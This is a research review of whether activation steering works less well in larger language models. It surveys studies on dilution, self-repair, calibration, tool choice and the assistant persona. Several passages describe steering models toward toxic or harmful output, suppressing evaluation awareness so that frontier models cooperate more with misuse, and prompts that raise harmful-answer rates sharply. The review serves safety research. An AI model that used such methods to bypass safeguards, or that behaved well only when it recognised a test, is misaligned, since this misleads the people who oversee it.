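The author also had doubts, and guessed in the comments that a specific false fact is an unusually hard target, perhaps combined with a lack of skill at steering. That would explain why steering was difficult overall, but the author was worried about the difference between model sizes. Several readers thought the method was too simple to support a general conclusion and suggested trying more layers, more varied questions or better vectors. One had tried a different technique on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit as the models grew. That technique works on the model's weights, though, so the result doesn't show that steering vectors would have done as well.

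The false fact probably matters. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that steered which software tool a model chose. On one list of tools, steering succeeded 81 to 100% of the time in instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. In four smaller models, it succeeded 27 to 92% of the time.

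### Steering towards English and towards harmful text

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) studied why Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 models (3, 7 and 32 billion) answer the same question differently in different languages. In their middle layers, the smaller models mostly used representations close to English, whatever the language of the question, while the larger models' representations stayed closer to the question's language.

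In one study, researchers built vectors that pointed from each language towards English, using the same 50 questions in both, and added them at the last token of the prompt. This made multiple-choice answers in other languages more accurate in the smallest Gemma model, where strengths between 2 and 3 worked best, but larger models gained less.

Lim and colleagues speculate that larger models may already answer so well that they have little room to improve, or that their representations may be less linear, which would make adding a fixed vector less useful. Their other results also suggest that if a larger model relies less on English-like processing, moving it towards English may not help, even when the vector works as intended. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering on two of the three tests seemed to bring the answers closer to the English ones while making them less accurate.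 The vector was changing the model's behaviour, but the steering would look like a failure if judged only by accuracy.

The persona hypothesis doesn't predict this decline, because nothing about a helpful assistant conflicts with giving a correct answer in Swahili.

It does fit the results of Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They wanted examples of bad output for training safety classifiers, so they steered only towards behaviours that go against the assistant persona: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that misrepresent a source document. They tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with four ways of computing the steering vector and ten steering strengths. One model rated how clearly each response showed the target behaviour, and another rated its coherence. Steering consistently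 gave better results in the smaller model, which surprised the researchers.

Because they tried ten strengths, this result is harder to dismiss than the Llama 2 result. But they compared only two models, so any difference in training could explain it. They also didn't test targets that matched the persona or were unrelated to it, so they can't rule out that the larger model was harder to steer towards any target. And they set the strengths as multiples of the steering vector rather than fractions of the residual stream, so the ten settings may have covered less of the larger model's range.

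### Dilution by later layers

The Llama 2 study suggests that a larger model's extra layers might weaken a steering vector's effect, much as a single thought has less influence on the outcome of a long train of thought than on a short one.

The residual stream is a sum, so later layers can dilute a steering vector by adding to the stream. Suppose the vector is one fifth as long as the stream at the layer where a researcher adds it. If the vector doesn't change what the later layers add, and they make the stream four times as long, the vector ends up at one twentieth of the stream's length. Some dilution happens in every model, because the stream generally gets longer from layer to layer. Dilution can therefore explain weaker steering in larger models only if it is greater in those models.

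The extra layers in a larger model don't necessarily dilute a steering vector more. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that activations at neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models, which means that each layer changes the residual stream less. The layers' combined effect on the vector could therefore be no greater than in a smaller model with fewer layers.

The Llama 2 results don't fit dilution well, because the larger drop in steering's effect came with the smaller increase in layers. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers. If steering works best 40% of the way through, the vector then passes through about 19 remaining layers in the smallest model, 24 in the middle one and 48 in the largest. The peak effect fell by more than half between the smallest and middle models, a difference of five remaining layers, but barely changed between the middle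 and largest, a difference of 24.

Stronger steering should also overcome dilution. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction that makes reasoning models reach their answers in fewer tokens. The researchers found it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, translated it into the activation spaces of models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and tuned the steering strength. It reduced token use by 30 to 35% in all three. Dilution may have made stronger steering necessary, but it didn't reduce the savings the researchers could achieve.

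One way to test whether dilution is the cause is to steer at every layer, which keeps renewing the effect. If the larger model is still harder to steer, dilution is probably not the reason. Deshpande and colleagues steered at every layer in their main experiments, and steering still worked better in the smaller model.

### Redundant recall and self-repair

The write-up of the Gemma experiment suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly. If so, several layers could each retrieve the fact that a caracara is a falcon, and later layers could restore the answer after steering overrides it at one layer.

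This explanation applies only to facts that a model has learned, so it can't account for weaker steering towards a tone of voice or towards one of two equally suitable tools. It also predicts that larger models will be no harder to steer on facts that no model has learned, such as the home town of an invented person. A decline of the same size on those facts would be evidence against it.

One commenter on the Gemma post thinks resistance to steering comes from self-repair, a broader effect that researchers first noticed when they disabled parts of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair is imperfect and noisy, and that it varies widely between attention heads (the units that make up an attention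 layer).

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in unmodified models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added to the residual stream. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's cancellation grew roughly in proportion. Layers cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. The researchers suggest that steering may need to be strong enough to exceed this correction, but they didn't test that.

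Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from components that always oppose the signal, rather than from a reaction to damage. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They then gradually varied the signal from those neurons and measured 81 later components that they had selected in advance. The contributions of 68 rose or fell in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Disabling the original neurons removes the signal that these components were already opposing.

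Counterweights of this kind would cancel a fixed share of every push, producing the same smaller log-odds shift as a pull back towards the persona. But they would make larger models harder to steer only if that share grew with model size. Ahmad and colleagues' models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Patrawala and colleagues report that the cancelling occurs at different scales, but not that it is stronger at larger ones.

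Base models can be used to test whether self-repair or the persona causes the decline. In one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, Patrawala and colleagues saw no sign of the cancelling at 5% of pretraining, but it had appeared by 21%. Ahmad and colleagues found the same cancelling in the base versions of their models. If self-repair is the cause, larger base models should also be harder to steer, whatever kind of text they are writing.

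Steering could also weaken in larger models because the vectors are worse, even if self-repair is no stronger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, nudged the activations of six models in different directions and measured the effect on later layers. Small nudges had little effect, and the models were more resistant to a mixture of two concepts than to either concept alone. If the usual methods produce less precise vectors in larger models, those models would be more resistant to them.

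It is also unclear whether this kind of error correction explains the Gemma results. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports sharper boundaries in larger models, based on OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar behaviour in several other families but name Gemma as a notable exception, although their work predates Gemma 3.

A more direct test is to measure how much of the steering vector remains a few layers after the researcher adds it. If the same fraction remains in small and large models, self-repair can't explain why the larger ones are harder to steer.

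### Less linear representations

A steering vector moves activations in a straight line. If the activations for a concept lie along a curve, a long enough push will take the model to a state that ordinary text never produces. One reader of the Gemma post suggested that these curves are more complex in larger models, which would explain why the larger Gemma models became incoherent before they changed their answer. This suggestion is close to the second explanation from Lim and colleagues.

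Steering every token with the same strength can fail to produce the intended output. When Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, they compared the best single strength with strengths chosen separately for each token. On text not used for tuning, the single strength produced a Chinese token 75% of the time and the adjusted strengths 78%. This gain is small and comes from one model, so it doesn't show that a fixed strength fails more often in larger models.

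At least among small models, there is some evidence that steering works better as size increases. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how directly a model represents a concept by applying the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and checking whether the correct next word ranked first. Concepts that scored well on this test were the easiest to steer. Billa then compared five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The average score rose from 0.055 to 0.118, the number of steerable concepts from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect of steering on the probability of the target word from 0.011 to 0.037. The average score and the number of steerable concepts levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

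So representations became more linear as these models grew, and steering worked better. But the comparison ends at about 7 billion parameters, where the Llama 2 decline begins, and it covers only single-word answers.

Lim and colleagues' observations don't clearly support the explanation either. Activations were more tightly grouped by language in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 9-billion-parameter one, which should make it easier to draw a straight line from one language to another.

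If steering weakens in larger models because their representations are less linear, a linear classifier should detect the target concept less accurately in a larger model's activations. Steering methods that follow the curve of the representations should also weaken less than simply adding a steering vector. The failure of either prediction would count against this explanation.

### A ceiling on the score

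A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can't refuse many more. If larger models refuse more often before steering, the measured effect of adding a refusal vector can shrink with size even when the vector works equally well in every model. The table shows three invented models that differ only in how often they refuse before steering. Adding the vector raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 in each model, and subtracting it lowers them by 1.

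| Refusal rate before steering | After adding the vector | After subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% (+16.4 points) | 46.2% (−23.8 points) |
| 95% | 98.1% (+3.1 points) | 87.5% (−7.5 points) |
| 99% | 99.6% (+0.6 points) | 97.3% (−1.7 points) |

These models reproduce both main findings from Llama 2: the effect shrinks as the starting rate rises, and subtracting the vector always does more than adding it. If the larger Llama 2 models refused more often to begin with, that alone could explain much of the result. The model in the last row refuses 99% of the time and hardly changes despite having plenty of room to refuse less, so having "space" to move isn't enough.

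The larger Gemma models may have had the same problem at the bottom of the scale, because a model that gives "falcon" a very high probability when asked about a caracara almost never outputs "owl" before steering. This can't fully explain the Gemma results, because the larger models became incoherent before "owl" appeared. Either steering shifted their outputs less, or "owl" was too unlikely to begin with.

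A firmer persona can cause a ceiling effect. If post-training makes larger models more committed to refusing harmful requests, they start closer to the ceiling. Lim and colleagues' accuracy scores are limited instead by how well the model can already answer.

The ceiling explanation fails if the shift in log-odds also gets smaller as models grow, or if larger models are still harder to steer on behaviours that every model shows about half the time before steering.

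## The view that steering holds up when it is calibrated to each model

In at least two of the studies that found a decline, the researchers set the steering strength without accounting for the length of the residual stream vectors. Larger models may therefore have received weaker steering, which would make them look resistant. If so, the decline should disappear when researchers tune the layer and strength separately for each model.

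Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this view. They audited steering in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the apparent trend with size depended heavily on how they measured it.

### The same coefficient is a different push in each model

In the audit, researchers steered models towards ordinary concepts such as Paris, Einstein, a piano and freedom. To make the vector for Paris, they averaged a model's activations over a few sentences about the city and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. They added the vector while the model processed short neutral prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a favourite thing. They measured how much this shifted the model towards continuing with words like "Eiffel" rather than words for a control concept, which for Paris was Tokyo.

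In the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the raw steering vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the residual stream, and this ratio did not consistently rise or fall with model size. A coefficient of 1 was therefore more than twice as strong, relative to the residual stream, in one model as in another.

In the audit, larger models looked easier to steer when every model was tested with one fixed layer, one fixed raw coefficient and a score based on the first token of the target word. The effect grew at every step from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues argue that the same method could equally well produce a decline, like the one in the Llama 2 study. They didn't repeat that study with calibrated strengths, so this explanation of its result is possible but hasn't been demonstrated.

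The clear rise appeared only when the researchers combined raw units, a fixed layer and strength, and the first-token score. When they kept the raw coefficient and the fixed layer but scored the target words against the control words, the slope was no longer statistically significant.

### Choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts

Even when strength is stated as a fraction of the residual stream's length, a comparison between models is unfair if the layer is wrong. Wu and colleagues first steered every model two thirds of the way through its layers, with a vector as long as the stream. A concept passed if its vector favoured the target words, the control concept's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. The pass rate was 88% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 25% in the 14-billion-parameter one, so steering appeared to work much less well in the larger model.

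They then chose a layer and steering strength separately for each model. They divided 24 concepts into four groups, tried every combination of three layers and five strengths on three of the groups, and kept the one with the largest average effect. They tested that combination on the fourth group, and repeated the process until every group had served as the test. The best of 15 combinations is partly lucky, so testing it on the same concepts used to choose it would overstate the effect of steering.

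| Qwen3 model | Pass rate at the fixed setting | Pass rate at the selected setting | Effect at the selected setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | +9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | +17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | +6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | +13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | +13.1 |

The effect is the change in the log-probability of the target words minus the change for the control words. In natural logarithms, the smallest value in the table, 6.9, means the target words became about a thousand times more likely relative to the control words.

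Every model did best when steered about 80% of the way through its layers, so the hand-picked layer had been too shallow for all of them. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the erratic results to the choice of layer and a smaller part to the steering strength. The apparent collapse is gone after calibration, though the improvement for any one model is only approximate because the two sets of pass rates come from different selection procedures.

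### How large a decline the audit could have missed

Across these five models, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings. At the lower end of the interval, the total fall would be

4.5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.5

The average effect is about 12, so a fall of 0.5 would hardly matter. Taken at face value, the interval rules out a serious decline over this range.

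The interval comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it shows how much the slope might change with other concepts, but not with other models. The models differ a lot. The effect drops by ten points between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then rises by six at the next size.

An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table, which treats the models as the sample, gives nearly the same slope, with an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. A second estimate in the audit, based on three test prompts per concept instead of six, again gives a slope of +0.31, but with an interval of −2.87 to +4.05. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall of 13 over the same range, more than the whole average effect.

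The audit could have missed a large trend, and Wu and colleagues claim only that they did not detect one.

The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, unlike the Qwen3 models, and they show no decline either. Billa reports a rise from 5 to 9 steerable concepts, but this counts concepts that scored above 0.1 on the test of how directly the model represents them, not concepts for which steering succeeded. The measured effect of steering did not rise steadily with size, and was about as large at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion. The average increase in the target word's probability was 0.011 in the smallest model, 0.038 at 410 million parameters, 0.022 at 1 billion, 0.030 at 2.8 billion and 0.037 at 6.9 billion.

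### The models above 14 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues also steered five larger models, and the effect was clearly above zero in all of them. This is good evidence that steering towards a concept still works at 70 billion parameters. The evidence that it works as well as in smaller models is weaker, because most of the larger models had smaller effects than others in the same family.

| Family | Effect in smaller models | Effect in the largest model tested (95% interval) |
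|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B: +11.0; 3B: +13.1; 8B: +11.0 | 70B: +4.5 (3.0 to 6.1) |
| Qwen3 | 8B: +13.2; 14B: +13.1 | 32B: +4.9 (2.7 to 7.2) |
| Mistral | 8B: +7.0 | 24B: +5.5 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: +21.0 | 27B: +22.9 (18.5 to 27.1) |
| Qwen2.5 | none tested | 72B: +7.1 (6.0 to 8.3) |

The Llama and Qwen3 effects fall by more than half. Adding the 32-billion-parameter model to the regression on the other five Qwen3 models would change the slope from about +0.3 to about −0.7 per doubling.

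Wu and colleagues don't read these numbers as a decline, because they tested the larger models with a coarser search of two layers and three strengths. It included the layer at 80% of depth, where steering worked best in the smaller models, but left out the weakest and strongest settings. If Llama 3.1 70B responds best to a vector a quarter as long as its stream, the search would have missed its peak. Running the same search on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models would show how much of the drop comes from the coarser search. Without that check, the audit's figures are compatible with a substantial decline above 14 billion parameters.

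### What the audit's score doesn't measure

The persona hypothesis predicts no trend in the Qwen3 models, because they are base models and the targets were cities, animals and objects that an assistant has no reason to avoid. A flat trend in these models would therefore be consistent with the hypothesis.

The audit also computes its score from the probabilities of a few words after a short prompt. Because the model never writes a reply, the audit can't measure whether it would return to the subject after drifting away. Larger models could do this much more often without changing the audit's results.

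A high score also doesn't mean that the steered model can still write coherently. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a two-sentence story while steering it with a Paris vector. When the vector was 0.2 times as long as the residual stream, the story moved to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian". The search for the best setting started at 0.25 in the smaller models and at 0.5 in the larger ones, so most of the strengths tested were probably too high for coherent text about this concept. The audit compares how far steering can move word probabilities in each model, but it doesn't establish whether the range of usable strengths gets wider or narrower in larger models.

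The late layer is also a limitation, because an intervention 80% of the way through a model passes through only the last fifth of its layers. If larger models are harder to steer because later layers counteract the intervention, whether through self-repair or a pull towards the persona, steering this late would hide much of the effect. In the Llama 2 study, steering had its peak effect about 40% of the way through the model, with most of the layers still to come.

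Steering at a late layer may also be a different kind of intervention from steering at an earlier one. Close to the output, activations nearly encode the next word, so a vector for Paris can directly raise the score of the word "Paris". This fits Billa's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, where steering prompts about London towards Paris worked at layer 22 of 26 but did nothing at layer 13. Calibration finds the layer where the measured effect is largest, which tends to be a late one for single words. Success with single words doesn't show that a trait such as cruelty, which has to show up throughout a reply, would be as easy to impose on a large model.

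### The wider range in Llama 3 70B

Hao and colleagues filled several of these gaps by steering instruction-tuned models towards behaviours, at layers nearer the middle. They found that Llama 3 70B reaches the same peak effect as the 8B model, over a range of steering strengths three times as wide, as the calibration view predicts.

The equality holds for multiple-choice questions of the same kind as those used to produce the vectors. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions that resemble real requests to a chatbot, and steering made no obvious difference to either model's behaviour on these. They averaged the results over all the behaviours, although the peak effect varied considerably between them, so the average could stay level even if some behaviours became harder to steer and others easier.

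They also conclude that larger models suffer less damage from steering. On the 540 questions, coherence fell much faster in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 70-billion-parameter model as steering strength increased. An unsteered copy of Llama 3 70B judged coherence and could have favoured text from the steered copy, but the difference between the two model sizes was large.

Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, appear to show the opposite. They steered both models at a strength of +2 and recorded the change in score. The table gives some of the results by how many examples they used to build the vector.

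| Examples used for the vector | 1 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | +3.2% | +2.1% | +3.2% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −9.0% | −13.8% | −7.4% | −8.4% |

The original caption labels these figures "degradation", which leaves it unclear whether a minus sign means a loss or a gain. But Hao and colleagues write in the text that 89 examples worked best for the smaller model and 55 for the larger one. The figures at those sample sizes are the highest in each full row, so a minus sign must mean a loss. On that reading, the larger model did worse than the smaller one at all ten sample sizes they tried.

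Differences in calibration make this harder to explain. A strength of +2 is at the top of the smaller model's useful range but only a third of the way up the larger model's. The larger model lost more even though it was steered less strongly relative to its useful range.

The two results could both be right if steering damages fluency and knowledge separately. The larger model may keep writing well while losing access to some of what it knows. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found a narrower usable window in larger Gemma 3 models, where the window was defined by whether the model could still solve programming problems. The window might therefore widen with model size when measured by fluency but shrink when measured by ability. Two experiments with different methods are weak evidence for this explanation, and the smaller Llama's slight improvement on the exam suggests that the scores are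 noisy by a few points.

### Tool choice in base and instruction-tuned models

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* has the most direct comparison between base and instruction-tuned models of several sizes. The researchers listed 15 software tools in a prompt, made a request that called for one of them, and steered the model towards another. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations for the two tools.

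The success rates of 81 to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters count any answer that begins with the same token as the target tool's name as a success. Requiring the complete name gives lower rates, but they still rise with model size. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the success rate was 31% at 1 billion parameters, 56% at 4 billion, 73% at 12 billion and 78% at 27 billion. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, it went from 45% at 0.6 billion to 78% at 14 billion.

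The best possible score was about 79%. Four of the tools have names that start with "get", and this method could change only the first token of the name, so it couldn't switch a model from one of those four to another. The largest models had almost reached this limit, and the test couldn't have shown any improvement beyond it.

Instruction tuning made steering work better.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
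|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% |

Steering succeeded less often in the base version of Gemma 3 4B than in the tuned version, and the gap was similar when counting only the requests that each version got right without steering (26% and 58%). Base models' weaker tool calling could still be part of the reason for the overall gap. Without steering, the base version named the right tool for two thirds of the requests and the tuned version for 93%.

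This result is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning makes models resist steering in general. The persona hypothesis predicts resistance only when the steering target opposes the persona. The result doesn't conflict with that hypothesis, because picking a tool is part of the assistant's job, even if steering makes it pick the wrong one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that post-training weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy, so the effect of post-training may well depend on the target.

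The gap between the base and tuned versions was also smaller at 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion. If it shrank because instruction tuning helps steering less in larger models, this might be an early sign of a firmer persona. The 79% limit is a simpler explanation, because the tuned 27-billion-parameter model had no room to improve while its base version did.

Steering success didn't keep rising with model size on lists of real airline, retail and other programming tools. With newly worded requests, the Gemma 3 models reached the target 31%, 48% and 36% of the time at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models reached it 51%, 53% and 39% of the time at 4, 8 and 14 billion. In both families the largest model did worse than the middle one. Tools with similar names may account for some of that drop, but the steady rise on the 15-tool list still isn't a general rule.

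The comparison across sizes has the same weakness as the audit's late layer, in a more extreme form. The researchers added the vector once, at the last layer, just before the model wrote the tool's name, so no later layer could counteract it. The steering had stopped by the next token. In every model, forcing the first token of the target tool's name switched more calls than steering did. In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers showed that steering at middle layers does more than promote the name, but they didn't run that comparison on the larger models.

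### A direction carried from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* describes a way to shorten a model's reasoning during generation by adding a vector that makes the model less likely to stop and express doubt about its work. The researcher built the vector from a single solution by Qwen3-1.7B and used a fitted linear map to translate it for each larger model. The method adds the vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, at a layer about 70% of the way through the model.

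| Qwen3 model | Length of the added vector relative to the stream | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.0 | 30% | −2.1 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 32% | −0.1 points |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30% | −0.6 points |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35% | −0.8 points |

These results come from 400 mathematics questions. Random directions put through the same maps made the answers longer, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the shorter answers.

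The savings are similar across model sizes largely because the researcher chose steering strengths to match them. Using a separate set of questions, the researcher looked for strengths that lowered each larger model's accuracy by no more than one point, then chose the one whose savings were closest to those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The experiment supports the calibration view by showing that a suitable strength exists at every size tested. It can't show that the models are equally easy to steer, because the strength could be different for each model.

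The largest model needed a steering vector twice as long, relative to its residual stream, as the two middle ones. This could mean that it is harder to steer, but the smallest model also needed a longer vector than the middle ones, and the linear map may have translated the direction less accurately into the largest model. There was also little room to increase the strength further, since at 2.0 the largest model kept writing until it hit the length limit in 39% of its attempts. The two largest models are also mixtures of experts that use only about 3 and 22 billion parameters per token, so the increase in size is smaller than it seems.

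The steering continues through the whole chain of reasoning, so the model has many opportunities to recover. In a test on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the vector still removed nearly all the paragraphs of doubt after 50 paragraphs. If the larger models had regularly overcome the steering, it would have saved fewer tokens. But double-checking is only loosely connected to the assistant persona, and a model that skips a check still gives the user what they asked for, so it may be less likely to correct itself than a model that starts insulting the user.

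### Steering in commercial frontier models

Nearly all the models discussed so far are open, so outside researchers can steer them. The companies that build the most capable models have also steered them, mostly in safety tests before release. Anthropic has published the most about this. Its tests often concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test would give misleading results, so the researchers use steering to suppress that recognition and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

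Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first safety report to use tools that examine a model's internals. Hua summarises the steering results in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. The researchers steered the model with SAE features related to evaluations and with vectors built from contrasting descriptions of a scenario as real or fictional. Steering made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes made its responses more misaligned.

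Later models gave similar results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness in that model modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the developer. Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview, and AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports the same pattern. Anthropic found that the effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly larger than in earlier models but still modest.

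Steering also works for emotions. Billa cites Anthropic research that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards negative emotions made them less common.

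Anthropic planned to use steering in a released product. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard that, in a narrow set of cases, would have steered the model without telling the user, so that it avoided helping to develop frontier models. After strong criticism, the company changed this within 48 hours, and the user now sees the request go to a less capable model. Critics objected to the secrecy, so the episode isn't evidence that the steering worked well or badly.

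These results rule out the strongest claim of decline, that steering stops working in the most capable models. Steering also increased cooperation with misuse, which shows that it can move a frontier model some way from the harmless assistant its developers trained.

Results from Anthropic's models can't show whether steering of the same strength has less effect in a larger model. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and successive releases differ in training as well as in size. A fair comparison would also need a smaller model steered toward the same target, with the strength calibrated to each model.

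The modest effects are also hard to interpret because the researchers steered evaluation awareness but measured misbehaviour. A small change could mean that steering hardly affected the model's awareness, or that it did affect awareness but the model behaves well even when it thinks nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 made the model talk less about being tested but had much less effect on awareness it didn't express. That favours the first explanation for at least part of the result.

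*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on the same target in open models. The researchers steered OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models to talk more about being in a test, trying a range of layers and strengths on each model. The best setting had some effect at both model sizes they compared and at every stage of training, including the base model, but the effect was larger in some models than in others. This is limited support for calibration, because the best result from many settings will usually be above zero by chance. To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues selected the setting on one set of concepts and measured its effect on another.

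## Whether larger models hold the assistant persona more firmly

The idea that a settled persona makes larger models harder to steer assumes that larger models have a more settled persona. The evidence for that is mixed. Larger models stay in an assigned character for longer, but they seem to drop the assistant role more readily when nobody assigns one. Every comparison across sizes uses models that also differ in their training, so none isolates the effect of size.

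### Where the default sits on the Assistant Axis

The most detailed measurement of the default persona is the Assistant Axis, a direction that Lu and colleagues located in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of their 275 roles, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. Another language model judged which answers were fully in character. The researchers averaged the residual stream over those answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

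axis = average for default answers − average of the role vectors

A model's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in that direction. Along the main direction of variation between roles, which closely resembles the axis, the default persona came within about 3% of the assistant end. Along the next nine directions, it was well inside the range. So the assistant is a distinct character, but its extreme position doesn't mean the model is hard to move.

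To test that, Lu and colleagues steered the models while they played 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, models usually take on such roles but still call themselves an AI. When steered away from the assistant end, Qwen began to mention a birthplace and years of work experience, and Llama, the largest of the three, was the most likely to change identity. However, the three models come from different families, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

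In conversations where other language models played the user, all three models also drifted away from the assistant end of the axis when the discussion was therapy-like or philosophical, but stayed near it while helping with code or writing. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but not how far the model would move from its previous answer (R² of 0.10). The models seem to adopt a role in response to each request more than they maintain one persona throughout a conversation.

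Qwen showed some sign of being pulled back to its default persona. When prompted to act as a broker of inside information, it gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary how-to questions, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues call this pull an "Assistant attractor", but it took a series of assistant-like requests to bring the model back.

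The researchers call the default position "somewhat fragile" because both deliberate prompts and ordinary conversation can dislodge it. Prompts that told the models to play a compliant character raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%. In Qwen and Llama, the researchers prevented nearly 60% of the harmful answers by stopping the activations from falling below a set point on the axis, with no loss of ability on their tests. The benefit of this limit suggests that the persona isn't firmly settled in these models.

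One experiment on Qwen3-32B fits the prediction that a pull towards the assistant would weaken steering away from it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) combined harmful requests in nine languages with a prompt to play a harmful character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help 51% of the time. Steering towards the assistant at a strength of 0.75 reduced this to 23%, while steering away at 0.5 raised it only to 58%. Per unit of strength, steering towards the assistant lowered the log-odds of such help by about 1.7, while steering away raised them by about 0.5.

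The asymmetry could also arise because steering far from the assistant tends to make text theatrical, and theatrical text is seldom useful for committing a crime. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether the asymmetry grows with model size.

### Personal conversations between copies of a model

The most direct comparison of default behaviour across sizes contradicts the persona hypothesis. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal topics, such as friendship and regret, without assigning either one a character. At three points in each conversation, the model filled in psychological questionnaires covering 40 scales in total. The table shows how many scales had no statistically significant change.

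| Family | Smallest model | Next size | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 23 | 70B: 6 | 405B: 7 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B: 27 | 8x22B: 19 | none tested |
| Qwen2 | 7B: 20 | 72B: 16 | none tested |

The smallest model in each of the three families was the most stable. In the conversations, small models tended to say that they were an AI and then explain the concept under discussion, while larger ones made up human details, such as memories and regrets. This may explain the difference in stability. Choi and colleagues think these made-up details then became part of the context and changed the later answers.

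This evidence counts against the persona hypothesis but doesn't refute it. A model that invents a childhood when asked about one may be playing along, which is arguably what a helpful assistant would do. The questionnaires measured traits such as extraversion and empathy, not how close the model stayed to the assistant persona, and a small model's answers may be stable because it makes less use of the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also note that when two models talk to each other, the effect of a long conversation is confounded with the effect of the partner.

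Small models also slip out of the assistant role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found SAE features in Gemma 3 4B that separate the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or story. Strong emotion from the user could activate these features even without an assigned role, and the model's replies became theatrical. Gemma changed at once, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B drifted over several turns. The two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference.

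### Keeping up an assigned character

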